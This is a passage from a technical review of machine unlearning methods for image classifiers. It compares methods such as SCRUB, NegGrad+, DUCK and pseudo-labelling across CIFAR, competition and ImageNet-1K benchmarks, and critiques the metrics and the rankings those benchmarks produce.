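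Plain SCRUB made the deleted images easier to identify than leaving the model unchanged. Rewinding mostly fixed this, although forget error varied widely over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. With All-CNN, a network built from convolutional layers, the rewound model's forget error was much closer to that of a retrained model, at 26.3% against 26.7%.

### Fine-tuning, gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and Bad Teacher

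Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on only the retain images, with the aim of making the network forget the rest. A network that already fits its retain images has almost no loss left to reduce, so its weights hardly move. Cotogni, Bonato and colleagues (2023), in *DUCK*, used 30 epochs and a high learning rate to make the weights change more. They note that the number of epochs matters a great deal, because too few fail to remove the forget set's influence and enough of them amount to retraining.

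Gradient ascent trains only on the forget images, with their true labels, and reverses each update so that the loss rises. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the true class, and it has no upper limit. When $p$ is 0.999, the derivative with respect to that class's score is only −0.001, so forgetting starts slowly. The derivative approaches −1 as $p$ falls, and the loss has no term to preserve accuracy on the other classes. Cotogni and colleagues stopped when accuracy on held-out images of the removed class reached zero.

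NegGrad+ adds the retain images to gradient ascent. If $L_{D\setminus S}$ and $L_S$ are the average cross-entropy losses on the retain and forget sets with true labels, it minimises

$$L(\theta)=\beta L_{D\setminus S}(\theta)-(1-\beta)L_S(\theta).$$

Kurmanji and colleagues proposed NegGrad+ as a fairer baseline than plain gradient ascent. They set $\beta$ to 0.95 on five-class data and 0.9999 on ten-class data, which reduces the weight on the forget term, $1-\beta$, by a factor of 500. They warn that the loss explodes when $\beta$ is too small. A value that works on one dataset can evidently be far from the right one for another.

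Bad Teacher, introduced by Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, trains the student to match two teachers. These are the original model, on some of the retain images, and a network with random weights, on the forget images. The training has an end point, when the divergence from the teachers reaches zero, but SCRUB's push away from its teacher has none. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues wanted to avoid total failure on the forget images, which would reveal that images had been deleted. In one test they trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 and then removed all pictures of babies. The student still labelled 77% of them as people, close to the retrained model's 82%. For lamps, the student put 5% in the right group, compared with 14% for the retrained model.

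### What the 2023 experiments found

Kurmanji and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a set of face photographs of ten celebrities, with ResNet-18 and All-CNN. These are their CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18 for bias removal, where a higher forget error is better, as error rates in percent:

| | Class removal: forget | Class removal: test | 100 images: forget | 100 images: test |
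|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| Retrained model | 100.0 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 17.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 91.3 | 17.8 | 53.7 | 22.7 |
| Bad Teacher | 94.7 | 19.6 | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| SCRUB | 100.0 | 15.7 | 70.3 | 18.0 |

In class removal, SCRUB's forget error was 100% on both datasets with both networks, with little loss of accuracy. The evidence for SCRUB is weaker in instance removal. With All-CNN on CIFAR-10, and with both networks on Lacuna-10, NegGrad+ produced a higher forget error than SCRUB, though SCRUB had a lower test error. The results may also understate Bad Teacher's performance, since no public code was available and Kurmanji and colleagues had to write their own version.

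To test label confusion, Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, trained a ResNet-18 and then made the mislabelled images the forget set. Among 2,000 test images of the two classes, the original model mistook one class for the other 356 times, the retrained model 31 times and SCRUB 30 times. Fine-tuning left 255 such mistakes. NegGrad+ cut them to 46, but only by misclassifying images as other classes. Its total error on the two classes rose from 31% to 41%, while SCRUB's fell to 15%.

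To test privacy further, they trained 256 additional models for a stronger attack, and SCRUB with rewinding again resisted best. SCRUB took an eighth to a fifth of the retraining time on CIFAR-10, but a third to a half on Lacuna-10. They concluded that it was "by far the most consistent" method across the three uses.

The largest experiment in the SCRUB paper used CIFAR-100 and VGG16, a network with about 138 million weights. SCRUB removed one class successfully, with a forget error of 100% and a test error of 38.3%, compared with 36.9% for retraining. When removing 10 images, it was far from matching retraining. The retrained model mislabelled 19% of those images, compared with 45% for SCRUB and 40% for SCRUB with rewinding.

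These experiments also left out the usual data augmentation, random cropping or flipping of training images, so the original models overfitted more than a modern classifier would. On CIFAR-10 they classified every training image correctly. SCRUB's early results are therefore not evidence of how it performs on ImageNet-1K models, which overfit far less.

### Methods that move feature vectors

SCRUB and the other four methods above define their losses on the network's outputs. DUCK, SCAR and contrastive unlearning work on the feature vector, the list of numbers that the last layer converts into class scores.

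DUCK first averages the feature vectors of each class in the retain set to find its centre. It then moves the features of every forget image towards the nearest centre of a wrong class, while ordinary training on retain images preserves accuracy. An apple might move towards the pears, for example, much as in pseudo-labelling. DUCK measures cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and has a minimum of zero at the target, so the forget loss can't decrease indefinitely. For class removal, Cotogni and colleagues stop this phase when forget accuracy drops below 1%. When removing individual instances, they stop when it reaches the original model's test accuracy. The limit is ten epochs. Two more epochs with a much smaller forget term then restore accuracy on the retained classes.

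SCAR, introduced by Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta in *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?*, drops the retain images. It refines the distance by using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a class spreads in each direction. To preserve accuracy, it trains the network to match the original model's outputs on images from an unrelated dataset. It still depends on information from the retain set, because the developer must store a mean and a covariance matrix for every class. The matrices take about 105 megabytes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with 512 features, and about 17 gigabytes for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, with 2,048 features. ImageNet's roughly 1,300 images per class are also too few to estimate such a matrix without smoothing it. Kim and colleagues ran SCAR with retain images, so their scores are for a different version of the method.

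*Contrastive Unlearning*, by Lee, Zhang and colleagues, pushes each forget image's features away from those of retain images in its own class and pulls them towards those of images in other classes, while training normally on the retain images to keep their features in place. In instance removal, this is meant to leave the forget image near the edge of its class, where unseen images tend to lie. In class removal, no retain image shares the forget image's class, so only the pull remains. The method saves time by drawing random retain batches instead of passing repeatedly over the whole retain set, as SCRUB does. With more classes, however, a batch is more likely to contain no images of the forget image's class, leaving nothing to push it away from. For a random batch of 256, the probability of this is about 8% on CIFAR-100 and 77% on ImageNet-1K.

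### Which methods need the retain set

Dependence on retain images becomes more expensive as the data grow, and it rules a method out if the developer no longer has them.

| Method | Retain images it needs | Their purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All | They are the only training data |
| Gradient ascent | None | |
| Random labelling, SalUn, pseudo-labelling | Optional | Protect the other classes |
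| NegGrad+ | All | Offset the push on forget images |
| SCRUB | All, in every restoring epoch | Repair the damage from pushing |
| Bad Teacher | A subset, though Kurmanji and colleagues needed all | Tie the student to the original model |
| DUCK | All | Locate the class centres and protect accuracy |
| SCAR | None, but a stored mean and covariance for each class | Locate the target classes |
| Contrastive unlearning | Random batches | Serve as points of comparison and protect accuracy |

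## Benchmarks on CIFAR-100 and smaller image sets

A paper that introduces an unlearning method usually compares it with a few others, in settings its authors chose. In Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, the organisers of the NeurIPS 2023 competition complained that inconsistent metrics and the lack of a standard protocol made it impossible to directly compare methods from different papers. The competition and four later benchmarks ran many methods side by side. None reported results on ImageNet-1K, and their rankings differ.

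### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

The competition was about instance removal. The organisers trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, and entrants had to make it forget the photographs of some people. 1,121 teams took part between September and November 2023.

Triantafillou and colleagues scored forgetting one image at a time. They took 512 retrained models and 512 unlearned ones, recorded each model's confidence in the image's correct label, and searched for the cut-off that best separated the two groups. If FPR and FNR are the two error rates of that test, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ for the image is

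$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

With $\delta$ close to zero, $\hat\varepsilon$ is 0.20 for an image whose test errs 45% of the time in both directions, and 0.85 for one whose test errs 30% of the time. The points for an image halve at every step of 0.5 in $\hat\varepsilon$, so the second image earns half as many as the first. The final score is the average number of points over all forget images, multiplied by the unlearned model's retain accuracy and test accuracy, each divided by the retrained model's.

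Most of the leading entries first damaged the network, then repaired it by training on images from the retain set. The method names in this table come from Cadet and colleagues, who later tested the methods on other data.

| Place | Method | Damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | Push predictions on forget images towards equal probabilities, then push outputs for forget and retain images apart | Ordinary training on retain images, alternating with the second push |
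| 2 | Masked-Small-Gradients | Reset the weights with the smallest gradients, after combining descent on retain images with ascent on forget images | Train on retain images, with smaller updates for the weights that were not reset |
| 3 | Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | Add noise to the convolutional layers, and again near the end | Train on retain images, with a different weight for each class |
| 4 | Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | Delete 99% of the weights and reset parts of the network | Train on retain labels while matching how uncertain the original model was |
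| 5 | Convolution-Transpose | Transpose the weights in the convolutional layers | Ordinary training on retain images |

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top entries with fine-tuning, NegGrad+, SCRUB, random labelling and SalUn. Several entries beat all five older methods, but the comparison favoured the entries because the entrants had spent weeks improving their scores on this metric, while the older methods came from papers that used other metrics. Fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting score, leaving accuracy on the forget images at 93.6%, compared with 85.6% for retraining. The fourth-placed method had the best forgetting score but lost the most accuracy, as expected after deleting 99% of the weights.

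Methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy often had very different forgetting scores, so the accuracy gap was a poor substitute for the full test. But the full test is hardly practical because it requires hundreds of retrained models.

### Eighteen methods in nine settings

In 2024, Cadet and colleagues published the broadest comparison up to then. It covered fine-tuning, gradient ascent, random labelling, seven competition methods, and eight methods from papers, including SCRUB and SalUn. They used five datasets, MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace (faces sorted into five age groups). They ran ResNet-18 on all five and TinyViT, a small vision transformer with about 11 million weights, on all but UTKFace. In each of these nine settings, they searched for good hyper-parameters for every method, then used it to unlearn a random 10% of the training images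 (4,250 on CIFAR-100) from ten original models trained with different seeds.

Their main measure adds up three relative errors. With $a_U(X)$ and $a_R(X)$ for the accuracy of the unlearned and the retrained model on a set of images $X$,

$$\text{deviation}=\sum_{X\in\{\text{retain},\,\text{forget},\,\text{test}\}}\left|\frac{a_U(X)}{a_R(X)}-1\right|.$$

For SCRUB on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the three ratios are 0.97, 0.91 and 0.96, and the deviation computed from the unrounded ratios is 0.15. Dividing by the retrained model's accuracy gives more weight to errors where that accuracy is low. A five-point error adds 0.05 to the deviation on the retain set, where the retrained model scores 100%, but 0.09 on the forget set, where it scores 55%.

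The accuracies in this table are percentages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the number of settings, out of nine, in which the method's deviation put it in the best of three groups.

| | Retain | Forget | Test | Deviation, ResNet-18 | Deviation, TinyViT | Times in best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 | |
| Original model | 98 | 98 | 56 | 0.85 | 0.61 | |
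| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 98 | 54 | 55 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 55 | 54 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 8 |
| Random labelling | 100 | 55 | 52 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 5 |
| Convolution-Transpose | 99 | 53 | 53 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 7 |
| SCRUB | 97 | 50 | 53 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 4 |
| SalUn | 98 | 49 | 51 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Bad Teacher | 98 | 68 | 54 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 2 |
| NegGrad+ | 89 | 59 | 49 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 5 |
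| Masked-Small-Gradients | 91 | 38 | 38 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 8 |
| Gradient ascent | 34 | 33 | 24 | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0 |

Gradient ascent performed worse on CIFAR-100 than leaving the model unchanged, with both networks. These results support Cadet and colleagues' recommendation to replace it with NegGrad+ as a baseline. Outperforming only gradient ascent is weak evidence that an unlearning method works well.

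Fine-tuning did surprisingly well for a method that never uses the forget images. Retraining took 182 epochs and fine-tuning was about five times as fast, so it had time for roughly 35 epochs on the retain set. This long training probably explains much of the difference from the SCRUB paper, where fine-tuning changed almost nothing.

Convolution-Transpose placed fifth in the competition, but the organisers left it out of their analysis because they couldn't reproduce it. In the benchmark, it ranked third on deviation and tied for first on resistance to a simple membership inference attack.

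### How the grouping distorts the ranks

Masked-Small-Gradients tied for first place overall, although it lost 17 points of test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Of the methods that produced usable models there, only gradient ascent had a larger deviation. Masked-Small-Gradients still ranked first because of how Cadet and colleagues turned deviations into ranks. In each setting, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the methods into three groups by how close their scores were. They then ranked the methods by how often each landed in the best group, using the other groups to break ties.

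Clustering the scores sensibly avoids treating a difference of 0.01 as a full rank, but one very bad score can cause methods with quite different scores to be grouped together. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, gradient ascent was the only method in the worst group, so Masked-Small-Gradients, which scored 0.71, was rated average along with methods that scored about 0.3.

In a worse case, on UTKFace, influence unlearning left the model practically unchanged. This method estimates how the weights would have changed without the forget images. The model still labelled all the forget images correctly, compared with 75% for the retrained model, and its deviation of 0.35 equalled the original model's. Influence unlearning was still in the best group because two other methods had deviations of 0.68 and 1.34. SCRUB was also in the best group on UTKFace, with a deviation of 0.29, but it was in the worst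 group on FashionMNIST with a lower deviation of 0.08.

The MNIST settings add mostly noise. Almost any network classifies 99% of the digits correctly, whether or not it was trained on them, and even the original model, with no unlearning applied, has a deviation of 0.01. Yet each MNIST setting counts as much as a CIFAR-100 setting.

SCRUB's only outright failure was on MNIST with ResNet-18. A method failed a setting if it didn't produce a usable model from each of the ten originals, so one diverging run was enough. Instability is a likely cause, since SCRUB's forget term has no upper limit. The task can't have been too hard, because SCRUB's deviation on the same digits with TinyViT was 0.01. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, failed in all nine settings. The MNIST failure had little effect on SCRUB's ranking. Even if SCRUB had reached the best group there, for a fifth time,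 it would have stayed behind random labelling, which was in the best group five times and the average group four times, because SCRUB also had a result in the worst group.

For CIFAR-100, the deviations are more useful than the ranks. Fine-tuning and random labelling have similar deviations, while SCRUB does somewhat worse on ResNet-18 and much worse on TinyViT.

### When lower forget accuracy counts as better

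Cheng and Amiri (2024), in *MU-Bench*, found instead that random labelling and SalUn were the most effective methods in general. They compared these two with gradient ascent, Bad Teacher and SCRUB on nine datasets, of which only CIFAR-100 was for image classification. The others held text, speech, video and images combined with text. They removed a random 1% to 10% of the training data in steps of 1%, repeated each experiment with five seeds and chose among four learning rates.

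Their scoring favors high accuracy on retain and test images and low accuracy on forget images, without comparison to a retrained model. They argue that an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one and still have forgotten, that retraining may be impossible when the data are gone, and that a retrained model often keeps an undesirably high accuracy on the deleted data. The first two points are fair, but the third is a poor reason to abandon comparison with a retrained model in instance removal, where high accuracy on the deleted images can be correct.

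On CIFAR-100, the scoring leads to strange conclusions. Bad Teacher lowered forget accuracy almost to chance (1% with 100 classes), but accuracy on the other images fell to 40%. Random labelling and SalUn preserved test accuracy but, according to Cheng and Amiri, failed to forget. SCRUB was about equally accurate on forget, retain and test images. A retrained model would also be about equally accurate on forget and test images, so SCRUB's result may be closer to successful unlearning than Bad Teacher's. Cheng and Amiri themselves warn that a very low forget accuracy could reveal which data someone had deleted.

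The overall lead of random labelling and SalUn therefore comes from other kinds of data, such as film reviews and questions about pairs of pictures, where both methods sharply reduced forget accuracy. It isn't evidence that they are the best methods for image classifiers. The membership results aren't reliable evidence either, because the paper gives the same five numbers for the attack's success rate in percent and for running time in hours, from 8.6 for gradient ascent to 14.7 for Bad Teacher. At least one of the two lists must be wrong.

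Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification*, also treated low forget accuracy as the goal. They removed 5% to 45% of the CIFAR-10 images at random from a ResNet-18 and a larger vision transformer (ViT). Retraining left accuracy on the forget images at 99% or more of its old value, and for ViT they concluded that retraining fails to achieve unlearning. Because retraining removes all influence of the forget images by construction, this result shows that low forget accuracy is a flawed standard for unlearning.

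The original models evidently overfitted very little, so they were already close to the retrained models. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other images, left the ResNet-18 unchanged and came closer to the retrained model than any other method. Random labelling did unnecessary damage, leaving the ResNet-18 with 97% of its original test accuracy after 5% of the images were removed.

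SCRUB's result in this experiment looks like an error. Test accuracy fell to 83% of its original value while accuracy on the forget images rose to 104%, the opposite of what SCRUB's loss is designed to do. Safa and colleagues set $\alpha$, the weight on agreement with the original model, to 0.001 and call this the SCRUB paper's default, but the smallest value Kurmanji and colleagues list in that paper is 0.1. A low $\alpha$ could explain the drop in test accuracy but not the gain on forget images, which would make more sense if the code had swapped the two sets somewhere.

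### Whole classes and individual images

SCRUB did much better when Safa and colleagues removed a whole class, rockets, from CIFAR-100. Forget accuracy fell to zero for every method in this table except Bad Teacher on ViT, which kept 11% of its original accuracy on that class. The table gives retain accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, and the score of a membership inference attack. A higher score means the forget images still look like training images.

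| | Retain, ResNet-18 | Attack, ResNet-18 | Retain, ViT | Attack, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 95.0 | 0.014 | 105.5 | 0.012 |
| SCRUB | 100.0 | 0.210 | 102.9 | 0.300 |
| SSD | 99.6 | 0.008 | 100.0 | 0.030 |
| Random labelling | 97.8 | 0 | 108.3 | 0.005 |
| Bad Teacher | 97.8 | 0 | 98.2 | 0 |

Safa and colleagues rank SCRUB first on ResNet-18 because it had the highest retain and test accuracy. However, it is the furthest of the four methods from the retrained model, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.8 for random labelling and Bad Teacher. Its attack score is also fifteen times the retrained model's. On ViT, random labelling has the highest accuracy, but it exceeds the retrained model's accuracy by about as much as SCRUB falls short of it.

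The retrained ResNet-18 is a doubtful reference. Removing one class in a hundred shouldn't make a network lose 5% of its accuracy on the other 99, so the retrained network had probably had less training than the original. The experiment shows that SCRUB can remove a CIFAR-100 class with little loss of accuracy, but not that it does so better than random labelling, because it covers only one class and reports no spread between runs.

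In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) tested both class removal and instance removal with the same network and data. They implemented 23 methods, including retraining, and used the hyper-parameters from each method's original paper. Their published results are for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They deleted all 5,000 images of one class in the class removal experiment, and 1,000 images drawn from all ten classes in one of the instance removal experiments. All figures are accuracies in percent. Test accuracy covers all ten classes, so losing one class lowers it by about nine points.

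| | Class removal: forget | Class removal: test | 1,000 images: forget | 1,000 images: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| SalUn | 3.5 | 84.3 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 83.7 | 98.7 | 92.4 |
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 0.0 | 83.4 | 99.9 | 92.3 |
| Masked-Small-Gradients | 10.5 | 77.3 | 87.9 | 84.2 |
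| Convolution-Transpose | 3.4 | 60.9 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| PGU | 85.1 | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.8 |

SCRUB removed the class almost perfectly but had no visible effect when used to remove individual images. PGU restricts its updates to directions that matter little for the retain images. Among the methods that preserved test accuracy, it came closest to the retrained model in instance removal, but after class removal its model still correctly classified 85% of the images in the class. Which of the two methods ranks higher therefore depends on whether a benchmark tests class removal or instance removal.

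The difference makes sense for SCRUB. When a whole class is forgotten, no retain image has the old label, so the restoring epochs don't train the network to predict it again. When the forget images are scattered over all classes, each restoring epoch trains on thousands of similar images with the same labels and undoes most of the forgetting.

Forget accuracy is an incomplete measure here too. When Li and colleagues removed 1,000 of the 5,000 images in one class, the SalUn model still labelled all of them correctly, compared with 93.4% for the retrained model. By that measure, SalUn seems to have forgotten too little. But a membership attack based on the model's confidence classified 99.3% of these images as unseen, against 13.7% after retraining. SalUn had made the network's confidence on them unusually low without changing the labels it predicted.

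The results also depend on which images are removed. For the 1,000 images with the highest loss under the original model, forget accuracy was 67% for the retrained model, 76% for SalUn and 99% for SCRUB. The network had to memorise these images, and removing them separates SalUn from SCRUB far better than removing random images does.

Li and colleagues also ran amnesiac unlearning in the strict sense, with a log of weight updates. The log took up 428 gigabytes, enough for about 9,600 updates to a ResNet-18. Test accuracy fell to 70% when they removed 1,000 scattered images and to 58% when they removed a class. This is consistent with the share of batches affected, since 1,000 random images out of 50,000 would appear in more than 90% of batches of 128. The method took 39% of the retraining time. Subtraction alone takes almost no time, so the method presumably included some repair training.

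### Architecture, settings and the share removed

Changing the network can change how the methods rank. On CIFAR-100, Cadet and colleagues found SCRUB slightly ahead of SalUn with ResNet-18 but far behind it with TinyViT, where SCRUB's retain accuracy dropped to 77%. Masked-Small-Gradients did better with TinyViT, where its score improved from 0.71 to 0.15 (lower is better). *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) has since provided a benchmark specifically for transformers.

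Hyper-parameters matter at least as much. Cadet and colleagues tuned Convolution-Transpose for each setting, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 its test accuracy was 6 points below the retrained model's. Li and colleagues used the settings the method's inventors had chosen for photographs of faces, and in their instance removal experiment its test accuracy was 27 points below the retrained model's. SCRUB's forget accuracy was 2 points below the retrained model's in the study by Cadet and colleagues and 10 points above it in the one by Li and colleagues.

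The two studies also removed different shares of the images, 10% and 2%, and SCRUB makes fewer pushing updates when the forget set is smaller. But when Li and colleagues repeated their instance removal experiments with up to 20% of the images, PGU remained closest to the retrained model, so removing a larger share was not enough on its own to put SCRUB ahead.

A newer result supports the same point with the share of data removed held fixed. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports removing 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, which matches one of the nine settings in the 2024 benchmark. Fine-tuning and SCRUB left forget accuracy too high in the 2026 paper, but in the 2024 benchmark they brought it to 84% and 85%, slightly below the retrained model's 87%. The obvious remaining differences are how the original model was trained and how the methods were tuned.

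Later work has added methods, transformers and harder forget sets, but its datasets are not much larger. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still tests removing about 10% of the images at random, or a single class, and its larger dataset is Tiny ImageNet. Older results have been difficult to reproduce even at this size. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on unlearning for image classifiers and found that 57% had public code, and fewer than half of those came with full instructions.

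### What carries over to ImageNet-1K

The CIFAR-100 deviations mainly measure how well a method undoes overfitting. The original ResNet-18 has a deviation of 0.85, of which 0.81 comes from the forget set, because it labels 98% of those images correctly and the retrained model only 55%. Lee and colleagues found much milder overfitting on ImageNet-1K. At that level, the forget set would add only about 0.05 to the original model's deviation, and a method with a deviation of 0.15, which SCRUB has on CIFAR-100, would score worse than the unchanged model.

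The class removal results are limited in a different way, because Safa and colleagues and Li and colleagues each removed only one class at a time. A method then has to protect the remaining classes from only a small disturbance. Kim and colleagues removed 100 or more classes from ImageNet-1K, which causes a far larger disturbance. A forget set of 100 ImageNet-1K classes contains more than twice as many images as all of CIFAR-100.

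The 2024 benchmark would be hard to repeat on ImageNet-1K. Cadet and colleagues ran each method 310 times per setting, including the hyperparameter search. Fine-tuning took about a fifth of the retraining time, and Kim and colleagues needed 78 hours to retrain on ImageNet-1K. At that ratio, 310 fine-tuning runs would occupy their graphics card for more than six months.

Reusing settings from a smaller dataset would save computation, but the competition's organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, found this risky even between datasets of similar size. They moved the methods from faces to FEMNIST, a handwritten-character dataset they had adjusted to resemble the face data in size and other properties. They tried the old settings first, then a light search with three values for each of three hyper-parameters. Some of the top entries fell behind random labelling, which did notably well after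 the light search. The fourth-placed method was by far the best with its old settings. The organisers caution that thorough tuning could change the order again.

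## Removing whole classes from ImageNet-1K models

Kim and colleagues ran nine unlearning methods on ImageNet-1K, removing 100, 200 or 300 of its 1,000 classes. Random labelling and SalUn, which had scored well in their CIFAR-10 test, left the ImageNet model barely able to classify. Pseudo-labelling, which differs from random labelling only in the choice of wrong label, removed the classes with almost no damage to the model.

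### One hundred random classes

The original model was a ResNet-50 that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch for 182 epochs. They trained the retrained model with the same recipe on the 900 classes to be kept. Gradient ascent, random labelling, SalUn and pseudo-labelling then used only the forget images. Fine-tuning used only the retain images, and the other four methods used both. After a search for good settings, each method ran five times. These are the mean accuracies in percent, with the product score AGL and the running time on one graphics card:

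| | Images used | Forget | Retain | Test-forget | Test-retain | AGL | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Retain | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 1.00 | 4,667 |
| DUCK | Both | 0.9 | 74.6 | 0.9 | 74.5 | 0.96 | 914 |
| Pseudo-labelling | Forget | 1.0 | 79.5 | 1.0 | 76.9 | 0.94 | 30 |
| Contrastive unlearning | Both | 2.1 | 73.9 | 2.2 | 73.3 | 0.92 | 568 |
| SCAR | Both | 4.2 | 80.5 | 3.9 | 77.4 | 0.87 | 567 |
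| SCRUB | Both | 1.1 | 67.3 | 1.1 | 65.7 | 0.80 | 330 |
| Fine-tuning | Retain | 9.9 | 79.5 | 10.5 | 76.0 | 0.78 | 1,201 |
| SalUn | Forget | 10.4 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 19.1 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Random labelling | Forget | 6.3 | 14.3 | 5.5 | 13.0 | 0.12 | 25 |
| Gradient ascent | Forget | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 0.12 | 27 |

The variation between runs is too small to explain the failures at the bottom of the table. The spread in retain accuracy over the five runs was about 2 points for random labelling, 1.2 for SCRUB, and 0.5 or less for pseudo-labelling and DUCK.

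Random labelling didn't remove the classes thoroughly, despite the damage it did. The model still gave 6.3% of the forget images their old label, a higher share than with six of the other methods. Freezing half the weights, as SalUn does, kept retain accuracy about 5 points higher but also left forget accuracy 4 points higher.

The comparison between random labelling and pseudo-labelling is the most informative one here, because both methods train on the same images for about the same time, yet their retain accuracies differ by 65 points. At a batch size of 256, one pass over 100 classes takes about 500 updates, with no retain images to correct them. During those updates, the network has to memorise arbitrary answers under random labelling, whereas pseudo-labelling mostly trains it to predict the class it already ranked second. The methods used different learning rates and numbers of epochs,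 but these settings were searched for both, so they alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Working out the product score

With $a_U(X)$ and $a_R(X)$ again for the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on a set of images $X$, as fractions, AGL is

$$\mathrm{AGL}=\prod_{X}\bigl(1-|a_U(X)-a_R(X)|\bigr),$$

where $X$ runs over the forget, retain, test-forget and test-retain sets. SCRUB's four gaps are 1.1, 8.7, 1.1 and 9.9 points, which gives

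$$0.989\times 0.913\times 0.989\times 0.901\approx 0.80.$$

Almost all of the loss comes from the two accuracies on retained classes, whose factors multiply to 0.82. These two numbers largely measure the same damage, so AGL counts it twice. A method that lowers both by 10 points scores at most 0.81, even if it forgets perfectly.

AGL also penalises accuracy above the retrained model's. Pseudo-labelling's retain accuracy is 3.5 points above that model's and DUCK's is 1.4 points below, so DUCK is penalised less. DUCK's narrow lead therefore depends on the retrained model, whose retain accuracy of 76.0% looks suspiciously low. Telling 900 classes apart should be slightly easier than telling 1,000 apart, yet the original model scored 80.1% on the same images. The retrained model of Lee and colleagues reached 84.5% on retain images and 77.6% on test images. With that model as the reference, pseudo-labelling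 would score 0.92 and DUCK 0.86. The data don't support a ranking between these two methods on accuracy.

### What the running times buy

Pseudo-labelling took 0.6% of the retraining time. SCRUB took 7%, about as long as 13 epochs of retraining. DUCK took almost 20%, just within the NeurIPS competition's limit of roughly a fifth. Fine-tuning took 26%, and the resulting model still gave a tenth of the forget images their old label.

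Skipping the retain set cuts most of the running time, but random labelling and gradient ascent then produce a useless model. Pseudo-labelling avoids this problem, and DUCK took thirty times as long to reach a similar result. Kim and colleagues observe that this differs from small-scale experiments, where methods that use retain images performed better.

For methods this fast, checking the result takes up a sizeable part of the total time. In one of the experiments, computing the accuracies for AGL took about 17 minutes, more than half as long as pseudo-labelling. None of these times includes the search for settings.

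### Two hundred and three hundred classes

Removing more classes hardly affected pseudo-labelling or DUCK, but SCRUB stopped forgetting. Each cell gives forget accuracy and then retain accuracy, in percent, after the removal of randomly chosen classes:

| | 100 classes | 200 classes | 300 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 / 76.0 | 0.0 / 77.7 | 0.0 / 78.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 / 79.5 | 1.2 / 80.2 | 1.0 / 81.1 |
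| DUCK | 0.9 / 74.6 | 0.8 / 78.1 | 0.9 / 79.5 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1 / 73.9 | 1.0 / 79.7 | 0.7 / 81.1 |
| SCAR | 4.2 / 80.5 | 15.0 / 80.8 | 13.7 / 81.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9 / 79.5 | 11.7 / 80.7 | 14.0 / 82.0 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 / 67.3 | 18.3 / 72.5 | 55.6 / 80.9 |
| Random labelling | 6.3 / 14.3 | 4.4 / 8.0 | 6.4 / 9.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 / 11.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 |

SCRUB's AGL score, computed from these accuracies and the two test accuracies, falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and then to 0.21. Kim and colleagues attribute its poor scaling to the forget term in its loss, which has no upper limit and can make training unstable. That explanation fits gradient ascent, whose retain accuracy collapsed to 0.3%, but not SCRUB at 300 random classes, where retain accuracy was higher than at 100. There, either the push away from the original model was too weak or the restoring epochs were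 too strong, so the network kept most of what it had learned about the classes it should have forgotten.

Contrastive unlearning came closer to the retrained model when removing 200 or 300 classes than when removing 100. Removing more classes should be harder, so the result at 100 classes is probably due to imperfect settings.

### Removing classes that resemble another dataset

When classes to forget are chosen at random, similar classes usually remain in the retain set. If a few dog breeds are in the forget set, dozens of others are retained, and a network will almost certainly still learn what dogs look like. Kim and colleagues therefore devised a harder test by removing the ImageNet classes most similar to the contents of a second dataset. For the second dataset they used Office-Home (65 classes of everyday objects), CUB-200-2011 (200 bird species) and DomainNet-126 (126 classes of mixed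 objects in photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art).

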